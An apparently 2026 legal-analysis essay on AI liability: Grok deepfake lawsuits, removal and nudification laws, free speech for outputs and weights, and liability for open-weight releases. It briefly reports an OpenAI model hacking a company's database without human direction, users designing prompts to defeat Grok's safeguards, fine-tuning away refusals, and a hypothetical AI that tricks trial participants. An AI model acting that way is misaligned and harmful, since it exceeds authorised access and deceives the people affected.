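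xAI's staff did not need to see every picture to know about the problem. By early January the trend was international news, and Musk had publicly enjoyed a mild version of it. The company could also benefit from the attention, and after 9 January anyone who used the feature on X was a paying customer. Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, accuses it of having "prioritized growth and engagement over safety," in Virginia Attorney General's Office's *Attorneys General Jones and Rayfield File Suit Against SpaceX*.

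X also gave the images an audience. An ordinary nudification app, which makes fake nudes from photos of clothed people, produces a file that the user still has to share. On X, the altered picture could appear where the victim's friends and colleagues would see it. Section 230 might protect X when a user uploads a fake made elsewhere, but it is much less likely to cover a picture that Grok made.

The company's best defence is that no filter is perfect. A strict one would block swimwear shops and medical illustrators, and determined users would still get around it. AlgorithmWatch (2026), a German group usually critical of technology companies, argues that a company should not be liable for misuse if it has taken appropriate security measures and its system does not explicitly facilitate sexualised deepfakes. This seems right, but it protects only careful companies, and the complaint about xAI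 in early January was that it had left out obvious precautions.

xAI could also argue that a determined abuser would simply have used another tool. One lawsuit that Techdirt describes has unusually direct evidence on this point. It alleges that a man in Wyoming made more than 7,000 abusive images from a photo of his stepdaughter, taken when she was 11, and that he chose Grok "because the platform was less restrictive than other AI models." If the plaintiffs can prove this, stronger safeguards might have prevented at least some of the images.

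### Why both can be liable

Under tort law, a court can hold both the user and the company liable. The user may have committed an intentional wrong, such as an invasion of privacy, while the company was negligent in leaving out a safeguard. As in the chatbot cases, the user's act would excuse the company only if it was unforeseeable. xAI might argue that the first few pictures were unforeseeable, although nudification apps had existed for years, but it could hardly argue the same about pictures from the second week.

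Dividing the damages between the user and the company is harder. Suppose a jury values a woman's loss at $500,000 and assigns 80% of the responsibility to the user and 20% to the company. In a state with several liability, each defendant pays only its own share, so if the user has no money, the woman gets $100,000. Under joint and several liability, she can collect the full $500,000 from the company, which can then try to recover $400,000 from the user.

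American states differ on how to divide damages between a negligent defendant and an intentional wrongdoer. The most recent Restatement on the subject recommends joint and several liability when a defendant negligently failed to protect someone from the specific risk of an intentional wrong. This rule is sensible for image generators because jurors will put most of the blame on the user who requested the image, and a company that paid only its own share would save little by stopping that user.

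State officials have also treated the responsibility as shared. In a joint letter in January, dozens of attorneys general asked xAI to make Grok incapable of producing nonconsensual intimate images and to act against the users who had produced illegal content, according to *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood of Nonconsensual, Sexually Explicit* from the D.C. Attorney General's Office.

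### The lawsuits

As of early December, no court appears to have ruled on whether xAI or a user must pay damages over a Grok image. The rulings so far concern procedure.

Women whose likenesses appeared in sexual deepfakes have brought a proposed class action in California, a suit in which a few named plaintiffs represent many people with similar claims. They want to hold xAI itself responsible for what Grok generated. In July a federal judge let them use pseudonyms, finding their fears of retaliation reasonable, as Law360's *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says* reports. Pseudonyms matter more here than in most cases because suing under her own name would draw attention to the pictures of a woman. In September the judge refused to pause the suit or move it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. The women still have to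 persuade the court to certify the class, which may be difficult if the pictures and prompts differ a lot.

Another proposed class action, filed in California in August, alleges that xAI used abusive outputs as training material and that this helped Grok make more of them, according to Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*. If true, this would make it harder to see xAI as merely the owner of a neutral tool. Internal training records could confirm or refute the allegation.

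xAI took the opposite position in July, when it sued one of its users. The defendant is Terry Harwood, a South Carolina man whom police had arrested on charges of sexually exploiting minors. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, writes that this is thought to be the first suit by an AI company against a user over its own system's output. xAI alleges that he designed prompts to defeat its safeguards and broke its terms of service. It also relies on an indemnification clause, a promise by the user to cover the company's losses, to make him pay for lawsuits that his victims bring against xAI. The case is at an early stage in a Texas federal court.

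xAI has a reasonable claim that Harwood broke the contract, if its allegations are true. The indemnification claim is weaker. It does not stop a victim from suing xAI, and it is worth little if Harwood cannot pay. If Texas law governs the terms, such a clause covers the company's own negligence only when it says so explicitly and conspicuously. xAI has already had trouble with conspicuousness. In a separate privacy suit, a California judge found that Grok's sign-up and chat screens did not give reasonably conspicuous notice of the terms, as Law360's *XAI Can't Send Grok User's Privacy Suit To Texas, Judge Says* reports.

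The terms can also be used against victims, though only those with accounts. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI in New York over Grok images of her. xAI then sued her in Texas, arguing that she had accepted terms requiring her to bring the case there, according to Law360's *X.AI Says Suit Against Mother Of Musk's Child Should Go On*.

The Labour MP Jess Asato filed a claim against xAI at the High Court in London on 3 June. *A UK MP's lawsuit could decide whether xAI answers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that users had made pictures of her in a bikini and an explicit video showing preparations for a sexual assault. She is suing for misuse of private information and breaches of data protection law. She wants damages, an acknowledgement that what happened was unlawful, and an order that xAI comply with UK law.

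English courts can protect information of a private kind even if it is false, so a fabricated picture could count as private information. Data protection law may suit her better. Her photo is her personal data, and a company that decides why and how to process such data is its "controller." When several controllers are responsible for the same damage, UK law makes each liable to the victim for all of it, and they can divide the cost among themselves afterwards. xAI would probably reply that the user alone decided why to process her photo. Her claim therefore depends on how much a court thinks xAI decided by designing Grok.

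Virginia and Oregon filed separate suits in their own state courts on 23 November 2026. The defendants include X and SpaceX, which now owns both X and xAI. According to *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026), both states argue that the companies harmed consumers by avoiding safeguards when they designed and launched the chatbot. Virginia alleges under its consumer protection statute that the companies misrepresented their safeguards and how well they enforced them. It seeks repayment for consumers and up to $2,500 for each wilful violation. As in the eight states' suits against OpenAI, Virginia can argue about the companies' promises without establishing who made each picture. However, this approach may leave out many of the women in the pictures, because Jones says he is acting for Virginians with X accounts who were misled, and many of the women may not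 have had one.

Oregon's lawsuit more directly addresses whether the companies are responsible for the images. It too accuses them of misleading people, but it also claims that offering Grok without adequate safeguards was itself an unconscionable trade practice. Oregon law allows up to $25,000 per wilful violation, and the state wants the court to count each misleading statement, omission or unconscionable tactic separately, so the total will depend heavily on how the judge counts violations. Baltimore's earlier *Complaint*, filed in March under a city consumer protection ordinance, seeks penalties and an injunction.

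### Removing a picture and withholding the tool

Statutes can avoid some of these arguments by assigning duties in advance, such as a duty to remove a picture after someone has published it, or a duty not to offer the tool, which applies before the picture exists.

The main American removal duty comes from the Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025. The Act makes it a federal crime, subject to some conditions, to knowingly publish an intimate picture, real or realistically faked, of an identifiable person without their consent. It also requires platforms that carry users' content to remove such a picture within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown and to make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission has enforced the removal duty since 19 May 2026, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Three Jurisdictions, Two Weeks* (2026).

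Under the Act, the user answers for publishing the picture, and the platform answers for leaving it up after a complaint. The Act does not require the company that made the picture to stop making more. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok produced about 190 sexualised images a minute. At that rate, it would have produced almost 550,000 in the 48 hours a platform has to remove one. The victim also has to know that the picture exists in order to complain. The removal duty would not have applied to images that the Wyoming man kept on his phone.

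Britain is trying to reduce the burden on victims. Its communications regulator, Ofcom, announced in May that it would recommend hash matching, which compares the digital fingerprint of an upload with those of known intimate images. This can find copies that nobody has reported, but it will usually miss a new fake because the fingerprint won't match that of any known image.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) goes further by adding a ban on nudification systems to the EU's AI Act. The ban began to apply on 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). No company may put on the market a system intended to make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent, or to make child sexual abuse material. The ban also covers a general image generator if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the system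 lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026).

The test for general systems resembles the one for negligence, except that a regulator can act before anyone is hurt. Safeguards should match the state of the art and account for foreseeable attempts to get around them. The company must also correct misuse that it observes or that someone reports. This test largely gives careful companies the protection AlgorithmWatch wanted for them, but a company cannot rely on that protection if ordinary users can get past its filter with an obvious trick.

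The ban would not have covered most of the bikini pictures that helped make Grok notorious. It applies to exposed intimate parts and sexually explicit activity, and its preamble excludes partly nude pictures that show neither. The women in the bikini pictures could still use national laws on privacy or image rights. Some limit is necessary, since few people want to ban every edited holiday photo, but the ban's limit excludes pictures that victims found humiliating. The Take It Down Act has a similar gap.

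Victims may also struggle to meet the requirement that the person shown be identifiable. In Tech Policy Press' *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers But Enforcement Remains Unclear*, the women's rights advocate Belén Luna Sanz argues that this requirement sets a much higher threshold for protection. The same article, written before the law was final, says that users would also be barred from creating such images. But the final text prohibits use by a "deployer," which the AI Act defines to exclude people using AI for personal, non-professional purposes. Prosecutors would probably have to rely on national criminal law to charge a man who uses AI at home to make a nude image of his neighbour.

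Minnesota has its own ban on offering nudification technology, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. It took effect on 1 August 2026, five days after xAI sued to block it. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, a federal judge refused to suspend the law, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'* reports that he also found the balance of interests "weighs heavily in favor of the state." Officials can enforce the law while the case continues, according to MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026). xAI has appealed, and the judge has not finally decided whether the law violates the First Amendment.

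### AI agents and hacking law

Courts face the same question when an AI system acts on a user's behalf. On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit ruled in a case about Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity with an assistant that can shop on Amazon for its user. Amazon had told Perplexity to keep the assistant off its site. When Perplexity continued, Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal hacking law, which punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorisation.

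A trial judge had ordered Perplexity to stop, but the Ninth Circuit overturned the order. The court reasoned that "whoever" means a person and that the assistant, however advanced, is a tool. It concluded that the user, not Perplexity, had used that tool to access Amazon's computers. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that the requests came from the user's browser and that Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's. EFF, a digital rights group that had supported Perplexity in court, calls the court's conclusion legally and technically correct.

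xAI might cite the ruling to argue that the user also makes the picture. It would not help much. Grok edits photos on the company's own servers, so the technical fact that favoured Perplexity points the other way. The hacking law also requires a court to identify who did the accessing, whereas in negligence a company can be liable for contributing to what someone else did. The judges expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort for its assistant's actions, as McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, points out. In comments on McCarthy's post, Goldman adds that a software company which does enough to help its users may at some point become the legally relevant actor, but that nobody yet knows where that point is.

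The ruling is also easiest to apply when the user asked for what the agent did. Techdirt compares the agent with the Morris worm of 1988, a program that spread across the early internet and disabled part of it. Although the worm wasn't a person either, a court convicted its author, Robert Morris, because he had released it and no user stood between him and the damage. The OpenAI model that hacked into another company's database in July 2026 is harder to classify, because no human decided to break in. The hacking law requires intent, so there may be nobody to convict, and the injured company would have to show that OpenAI had been careless.

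## Whether free speech protects outputs and model weights

AI companies also defend themselves with the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech." xAI is using it against Minnesota's nudification ban, and Character Technologies used it against Megan Garcia's suit over her son's suicide. The amendment applies even to private lawsuits because a court uses state power when it awards damages for someone's words.

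Companies and their supporters claim that an output is the company's own speech, that users have a right to receive it no matter who produced it, and that publishing a model's weights is itself expression. A court could accept one of these claims and reject the others.

Even if the First Amendment protects model outputs or weights, the government can regulate them if its rule passes the test the court applies. Strict scrutiny requires the government to show that the rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Intermediate scrutiny, which suits rules that burden speech only incidentally, is easier to satisfy but still requires a substantial interest unrelated to suppressing expression. If the First Amendment does not apply at all, courts will uphold almost any reasonable law.

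### The company as speaker

Volokh, Lemley and Henderson (2023), in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output*, start from the rule that companies have speech rights. A developer influences what its model writes by choosing the training data and using human feedback to change the answers. A newspaper's owner also influences the paper without writing it, by hiring reporters and setting procedures, and the First Amendment protects the paper. The three scholars are unsure this argument works, because nobody at the company has read most of the answers, and if indirect influence were enough, ordinary business decisions such as hiring might count as speech too.

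In *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, Salib (2024) argues that protected speech has to be a communication from someone with First Amendment rights, and that no such person is communicating through a model's outputs. The model has no constitutional rights. The outputs are not the user's speech, because he asks a question to get something other than his own thoughts. The developer is not communicating either. The Supreme Court protected video games in 2011 because designers can convey ideas through them, but developers build a general model to express almost anything, including opinions they would reject. A corporation's speech rights come from the people in it, so if none of them is speaking, the corporation isn't either.

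Salib's premise about developers is the easiest to attack. Özden (2026), in *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn’t Make*, points out that Anthropic trains its Claude models on a written constitution of values. Özden compares this with *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), in which the Supreme Court treated a designer's custom wedding websites as speech even though she sold them. At a September 2026 panel held by NetCaucus (2026), Corbin Barthold of the trade group NetChoice said that developers also make expressive decisions when they choose a model's sense of humour and how firmly it disagrees with users. Megan Iorio of the privacy group EPIC thought that some design choices are expressive but many are not.

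Iorio's position seems right. A developer that trains its model to refuse racist jokes is expressing a view, but this does not make the model's answers about crop pests the developer's message. Barthold's argument would also apply to the suicide cases, since sycophancy depends partly on how firmly a model disagrees. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, compare AI software to a skyscraper, which has expressive features as well as fire exits. An architect's freedom of expression does not extend to leaving out the exits, and a court could treat a safeguard for suicidal users the same way.

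### The user's right to receive answers

Volokh and his co-authors think that users' rights are a better basis for protection. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. The Court relied on the rights of the recipients, not those of the foreign governments that sent it. Americans similarly have a right to read Aristotle, even though he has no constitutional rights. On this view, a chatbot's answer can be protected even if no one with rights wrote it. Users also have a right to speak, and many of them draft their writing with a model, so Volokh and his co-authors compare the model to a camera that someone uses to film the police.

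Salib accepts that users have these interests but thinks the interests get weaker protection. He argues that courts should apply intermediate scrutiny or a more lenient standard when the government restricts a tool for speaking or restricts listening to a speaker who has no rights.

The two sides agree about the most alarming cases. The free-speech group FIRE warned in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) that without protection for outputs the government would have "almost limitless power" over what AI may tell people. Salib and fellow law professors Doni Bloomfield and Alan Rozenshtein write in Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* that courts would rightly strike down a ban on AI criticism of the government. Sunstein (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment*, calls it essential to ask whether a restriction targets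 a viewpoint, a subject or neither. This is probably more useful than asking whether outputs are speech in general.

The disagreement matters more for safety rules. A ban on instructions for making nerve gas is based on content, so it would normally trigger strict scrutiny if outputs were fully protected. Salib thinks a very narrow ban might survive. But filters are imprecise, so an effective rule may also have to cover instructions for making tear gas or rat poison, and a judge could find that too broad.

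### What the *Garcia* court decided

Character Technologies argued that its users' right to receive the chatbot's output barred all of Garcia's claims. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' rights. She compared the company to a beer seller that the Supreme Court had allowed to assert the rights of young men it could not legally serve.

The company still had to show that the output was speech. It pointed to video games and social media, which the First Amendment protects, but Conway found that it had not explained how a chatbot resembled them in the relevant way. She also cited Justice Amy Coney Barrett's separate opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a Supreme Court case about content moderation. Barrett asked whether a human makes an expressive choice when a platform lets a large language model decide which posts are hateful. Conway wrote that she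 was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage."

She did not hold that chatbot output is unprotected, and she could have reached a different conclusion later in the case.

The post on Eric Goldman's blog calls the ruling plainly wrong, because words strung together are speech by definition and the only real question is who the speaker is. Goldman adds that Barrett's opinion is not binding, and that Conway did not discuss *Angelilli v. Activision*, in which another federal judge rejected claims about addiction to the game platform Roblox partly on First Amendment grounds. *Lamont* supports his criticism, since it protected readers without requiring the sender to have rights. But people wrote the propaganda in *Lamont*, whereas Conway doubted whether anyone is expressing anything when a model writes. No earlier case about listeners had to decide that question.

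The case settled before any appeal, and as of early December 2026 no American court appears to have finally ruled on whether a chatbot's output is protected speech. The issue has come up again in a federal lawsuit over the shooting at Florida State University. A victim's widow, who says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack, argues that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

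### Own speech or someone else's information

A company that calls an output its own speech gains a constitutional defence but weakens its defence under Section 230, which covers only information from someone else. If a chatbot invents a claim that a roofer stole from a charity, for example, that claim cannot be both the company's own message and another person's information. Lawyers may argue both positions in the alternative, but a judge who accepts one has a good reason to reject the other. Claiming authorship could also make it harder for the company to deny fault, since the plaintiff will ask why it chose to express something false.

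The positions are compatible when a company only selects or arranges what other people wrote. A newspaper editor expresses a judgement by choosing which letters to print, even though readers wrote them. In *Moody*, the Supreme Court's majority likewise treated a curated collection of other people's posts as expressive. The appeals court in *Anderson v. TikTok* concluded from this that TikTok's recommendations fell outside Section 230. That does not follow, because protection under Section 230 depends on who supplied the video, not on who chose to recommend it.

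Platforms could lose both their Section 230 and First Amendment defences. Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026) reports that in August 2026 a federal court in San Jose held that the First Amendment protects blocking content but not recommending it. The article strongly criticises the decision. If a judge combined this ruling with *Anderson*, a recommendation would be TikTok's own expression under Section 230 but not protected expression under the Constitution. These two positions seem inconsistent.

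Relying on users' rights avoids the conflict because the company does not have to say who the speaker is. Goldman compares this to writing in the passive voice and thinks Character Technologies gave up some of its strongest arguments by doing it. He is also uncomfortable celebrating a listener's right to receive messages when the listener was a boy who allegedly became addicted to them and killed himself.

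### Defamation, incitement and instructions for crime

Even fully protected speech can lead to liability. Volokh (2024), in *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability*, writes that AI output is probably protected much as human writing is, but that existing exceptions such as defamation still apply. The Constitution mainly affects a defamation suit by requiring proof of fault, so the owner of a falsely accused business can still win.

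Incitement is much harder to prove. Under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), a state may punish someone for advocating crime only if the words are directed to producing imminent lawless action and are likely to produce it. Nobody at an AI company normally intends a particular answer, so Salib doubts that even dangerous outputs could meet this test. Companies can also cite *Herceg v. Hustler* (1987), in which a 14-year-old died after apparently trying a sexual practice described in a magazine. A jury awarded his family damages, but the appeals court reversed because the article was not incitement. A family suing over a chatbot would reply that the magazine printed the same article for everybody, whereas the chatbot was answering a boy who had told it he was suicidal.

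The leading case on instructions for crime is *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997). Paladin had published *Hit Man*, a manual for contract killers, and a man who followed it murdered a woman, her disabled son and the boy's nurse in Maryland. The victims' relatives sued Paladin for aiding and abetting the murders. A federal appeals court held that the First Amendment did not bar the suit, because the book gave detailed practical help rather than merely advocating killing in the abstract. Paladin later settled.

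*Rice* would be less useful to the Florida widow than it first appears. To get an early ruling on the constitutional question, Paladin conceded that it intended criminals to use the book. OpenAI has made no such concession. The court suggested that the First Amendment might protect a publisher who merely knew or could foresee that someone might misuse its information. If ChatGPT's output counts as fully protected speech, foreseeability may not be enough to make OpenAI liable. Otherwise, the widow can rely on ordinary negligence, for which foreseeability is central.

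### Encryption code and model weights

The argument that publishing weights is expression comes from lawsuits over encryption in the 1990s. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, had written an encryption program called Snuffle. The State Department refused him the licence he needed to share either the source code or his paper about it. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, explains that a panel of the Ninth Circuit sided with Bernstein in 1999 because cryptographers use source code to express ideas to each other, much as mathematicians use equations. The panel expressly declined to rule on object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs.

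*Bernstein* is not a binding precedent. The Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion so that a larger group of its judges could rehear the case, but the government settled first and let Bernstein post his work. The Sixth Circuit did set a precedent in *Junger v. Daley* (2000). Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to put encryption programs on his website. Officials had told him that he could export the code in a printed book without a licence but needed one to export it electronically. The court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It added that judges should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for restricting it.

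In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the federal appeals court in New York agreed that a program for unlocking DVDs was partly speech, but upheld an order against distributing it because the order targeted the program's function. So even when code counts as speech, courts may allow restrictions aimed at what it does.

Rozenshtein thinks weights have an even weaker claim to free speech protection. An engineer can read a short program and see how it works, but weights are a list of billions of numbers that mean nothing to a reader until a computer runs or analyses them. They resemble object code in this respect. He also rejects the argument that publishing weights is expressive because people can learn from them, since people can also learn about a padlock by taking it apart, and that does not make the padlock speech.

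Paradis (2024) gives the best reply in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*. The First Amendment protects music and pictures even though people can't read the grooves of a CD or the numbers in a digital photograph, any more than they can read model weights. Developers also select the text used to train a model, and *Moody* protects curated collections. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would give different answers from one trained on MSNBC's, so Paradis concludes that the weights represent a point of view.

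Paradis is right that being unreadable is not enough reason to deny weights protection. But a CD player reads one particular song from a disc, while a model's weights can produce countless contradictory texts, most of which nobody chose. The comparison with an edited collection fits a model carefully trained to express a political outlook better than it fits a general model. A law that banned the weights of either kind of model because of their politics should fail.

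People who want to use a model also have rights. Rozenshtein accepts that a restriction on weights could violate those rights if it stopped people from using models at all, but notes that most people use hosted ones. That answer works well for someone who wants help with a letter, but less well for a journalist who wants to keep her prompts off a company's servers or a researcher who needs to alter the model.

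### Permission before publication

A rule that requires official permission before publication is a prior restraint, which American courts distrust more than any other restriction on speech. Mark and Scher distinguish an outright ban on publishing from a licensing scheme. An outright ban is presumed unconstitutional unless the government proves a direct, immediate and irreparable danger. They think this standard would apply to a law classifying AI research papers as secret, but they expect courts to be more tolerant of a licensing scheme for releasing models, even if models have some First Amendment protection.

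The procedure for approving models would matter a great deal. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a film censor must decide quickly, face prompt review by a judge, and bear the burden of justifying a refusal. The Ninth Circuit panel in *Bernstein* objected to the encryption rules partly because they let officials delay publication indefinitely without clear criteria. A rule that let an agency withhold approval of a model indefinitely would face the same objection.

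Suppose a law forbids publishing the weights of any model that, in testing, gives substantial help with making biological weapons. If weights are not expression, the law needs only a reasonable basis. If courts treat them like the DVD program, intermediate scrutiny applies, and the law would probably pass because it targets what the model does. Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein reached this conclusion about SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. They added that rejecting safety certifications without reading them, or deliberately setting impossible standards, would fail even intermediate scrutiny. On Paradis's view, strict scrutiny would apply, and the government would have to show that a narrower measure would not work.

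Nobody can recall published weights, which would help the government prove irreparable harm, but only if the danger is not already public. In 1979 a federal judge temporarily stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case six months later, after similar information appeared elsewhere. A court might be reluctant to block the release of weights if people could already download an equally dangerous model.

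## Liability for what others do with released weights

A government that allows a developer to publish a model's weights may still let victims sue the developer for harm that others cause with them. Suppose an imaginary company, Larch AI, publishes the weights of a capable model trained to refuse to help with hacking. A stranger fine-tunes the model to remove the refusals and uses the altered copy to shut down a hospital's computers, and several patients die. The stranger is liable, but the police may never find him. No American court appears to have decided whether a developer in Larch's position is also liable.

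### Obstacles to a claim

Courts usually ask only whether a defendant could have foreseen the general kind of harm, so a developer that releases a model's weights has a weak defence if it argues only that it had never heard of the attacker or the victim. People routinely remove safeguards from open models, and if the developer's own tests showed that its model could break into poorly defended networks, it can hardly claim that such an attack was unforeseeable. The defence is much stronger when nobody had thought to test for that kind of harm. But courts would also have to treat a failure to test as careless, because otherwise a developer could protect itself by not testing.

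Larch would also blame the criminal. A deliberate crime can break the causal link, but generally not when the risk of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. A 2005 federal law protects gun makers from most lawsuits over crimes committed with their products, but AI developers have no such statute. The law professor Gabriel Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, adds that nobody can make a gun that works for home defence but not for murder, whereas AI developers can build safeguards against misuse. His distinction is weaker for open weights, because users can remove the safeguards. It still has some force, because a developer can leave dangerous material out of the training data, and a criminal would then have to train the model on it.

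Product liability law also gives manufacturers a defence when someone has substantially modified their product. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), New York's highest court rejected an injured worker's claim against the maker of a moulding machine because his employer had cut a hole in its safety gate. But in *Lopez v. Precision Papers* (1986), the same court let a claim proceed over a forklift with a removable overhead guard, because the maker had arguably designed it for use without one. Fine-tuning away a model's refusals falls somewhere between these cases. Larch published the model in a form that people could alter and knew that some would, but it did not intend anyone to remove the refusals.

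The hospital must also prove that the attacker used Larch's model. Experts can rarely tell from computer code which model wrote it, and Larch has no logs. If the police seize the attacker's computer, experts can compare the weights on it with published ones, because a lightly fine-tuned copy stays numerically close to the original. Without the computer, the claim will probably fail. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the California Supreme Court divided damages among drug companies by market share because the women suing could not tell which company had made the drug that harmed them. But those companies had all made the same drug, while AI models differ in what they can do. Even if the hospital identifies the model, Larch can argue that the attacker would have succeeded with another one.

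### Three possible rules

Under a rule of no liability after release, victims could sue only the people who misused the model. This would suit volunteers and developers of harmless models, who would be certain of their legal position. But a developer that tested its model for months would be no better off in court than one that never tested it. Companies that offer hosted access would still be liable for their mistakes, so the rule would reward a company for releasing the weights and giving up control of the model.

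Under negligence law, Larch might be liable because it ignored its test results or because it could have offered hosted access instead of publishing the weights. Weil doubts that courts will examine the decision to release. When a driver hits someone, a court asks whether he was speeding or texting, not whether he needed such a large car or whether the trip was worth the risk. A court might likewise check that Larch ran the usual tests and never ask whether it should have published the weights. This is a weakness of negligence law, but publishing weights is a single, documented decision with obvious alternatives, so judges may find it easier to review than a driver's reasons for a trip.

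Under strict liability, a court would not have to decide which tests were adequate, and Larch would have a reason to look for precautions that the industry has not yet adopted. The hospital would still have to prove causation. Courts rarely apply strict liability to dangerous objects that have left a defendant's possession, so the rule would probably need legislation.

Negligence seems the best rule for most models, as long as courts are willing to review the decision to release the weights. The case for strict liability is strongest for rare and very large losses.

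### Altered copies under SB 1047

California came close to enacting a duty of care for model releases. *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 computing operations. It would have banned the release of such a model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a "derivative" would cause or materially enable a critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The state's attorney general could have sued to enforce it.

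Derivatives included exact copies and copies combined with other software. Someone who fine-tuned a model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, became the developer of a new model and took on the developer's duties. Below that level, the original developer was supposed to remain responsible for anticipating what the altered copy might do. But the final text, read literally, counted a lightly fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million. This looks like a drafting mistake, since removing safeguards usually costs far less.

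The bill also addressed the problem of proof by requiring developers to take reasonable care to ensure that critical harms could be traced to the model or derivative responsible, according to the copy in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024). Developers also had to be able to shut down their models, but only the copies they controlled, because they could not shut down copies that others had downloaded. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) described liability under the bill as limited to models that developers directly control. That limit applied to the shutdown duty but not to the ban on unreasonably risky releases.

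Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he objected that the bill covered only the largest models, although smaller ones might prove just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether anyone was using a model in a risky setting. He did not criticise the bill's treatment of altered copies of models.

### When the loss exceeds the developer's assets

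In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) proposes combining strict liability with compulsory insurance and a new kind of punitive damages. He argues that developers take too many risks because other people bear most of the harm. Strict liability alone cannot correct this for the worst risks, because a company cannot pay more than it has.

Suppose Larch has assets of $2 billion, and its release carries a one-in-1,000 chance of a catastrophe that causes $100 billion of losses. The expected harm is $100 million, but Larch would go bankrupt after paying $2 billion, so its expected liability is only $2 million. Larch could halve the chance of the catastrophe by spending $10 million on a precaution.

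| | Without the precaution | With the precaution | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm to everyone | $100 million | $50 million | $50 million |
| Larch's expected liability without insurance | $2 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Premium for $30 billion of insurance | $30 million | $15 million | $15 million |

For society, the precaution is clearly worth its cost, but an uninsured Larch would be spending $10 million to save itself $1 million. Those figures would be the same if the possible loss were $1 trillion.

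If the law required Larch to buy $30 billion of cover, the precaution would pay for itself by cutting Larch's premium by $15 million (leaving out the insurer's costs and profit). Larch would also face the cost as soon as it published the weights, and would have to convince a cautious insurer of its view of the risk. This works only if the insurer can check that Larch took the precaution. The victims of a catastrophe would still bear most of their losses.

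For risks too large to insure, Weil would add punitive damages after a near miss. He imagines an AI system that runs a drug trial and tricks 100 people into taking part, each of whom suffers $100,000 of harm. A jury finds that using the system also created a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each of the 100 participants would also receive $20 million in punitive damages.

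Weil acknowledges that current law normally requires malice or recklessness for punitive damages, and that courts dislike awards far larger than the harm. The awards in his example are 200 times the harm. A statute could remove the malice or recklessness requirement, but the limit on size is partly constitutional. The Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few awards well above a single-digit multiple of the harm will be valid. Some states, including California, also forbid companies to insure against punitive damages.

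If Larch can pay at most $2 billion each time, it would bear the full expected cost of a $100 billion catastrophe only if there were at least 50 near misses for each one. Developers might also learn to prevent the small accidents without making a catastrophe less likely. In a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* on the forum LessWrong, Weil accepts this danger and says that the damages should depend heavily on how strongly the small harm is correlated with the large risk. Open weights make his remedy harder to use, because a near miss on a stranger's computer may never be discovered.

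### Insurers' exclusions

Compulsory insurance requires insurers willing to sell it, and they have been pulling back from covering AI. Ordinary business policies used to cover AI losses because they didn't exclude them. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) explains that ISO, which drafts standard American policy wording, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The broadest removes cover for injury and damage "arising out of" the technology. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes two narrower versions, one limited to injury and damage from a company's products and finished work. That version matters most to a company that builds an open model into something it sells.

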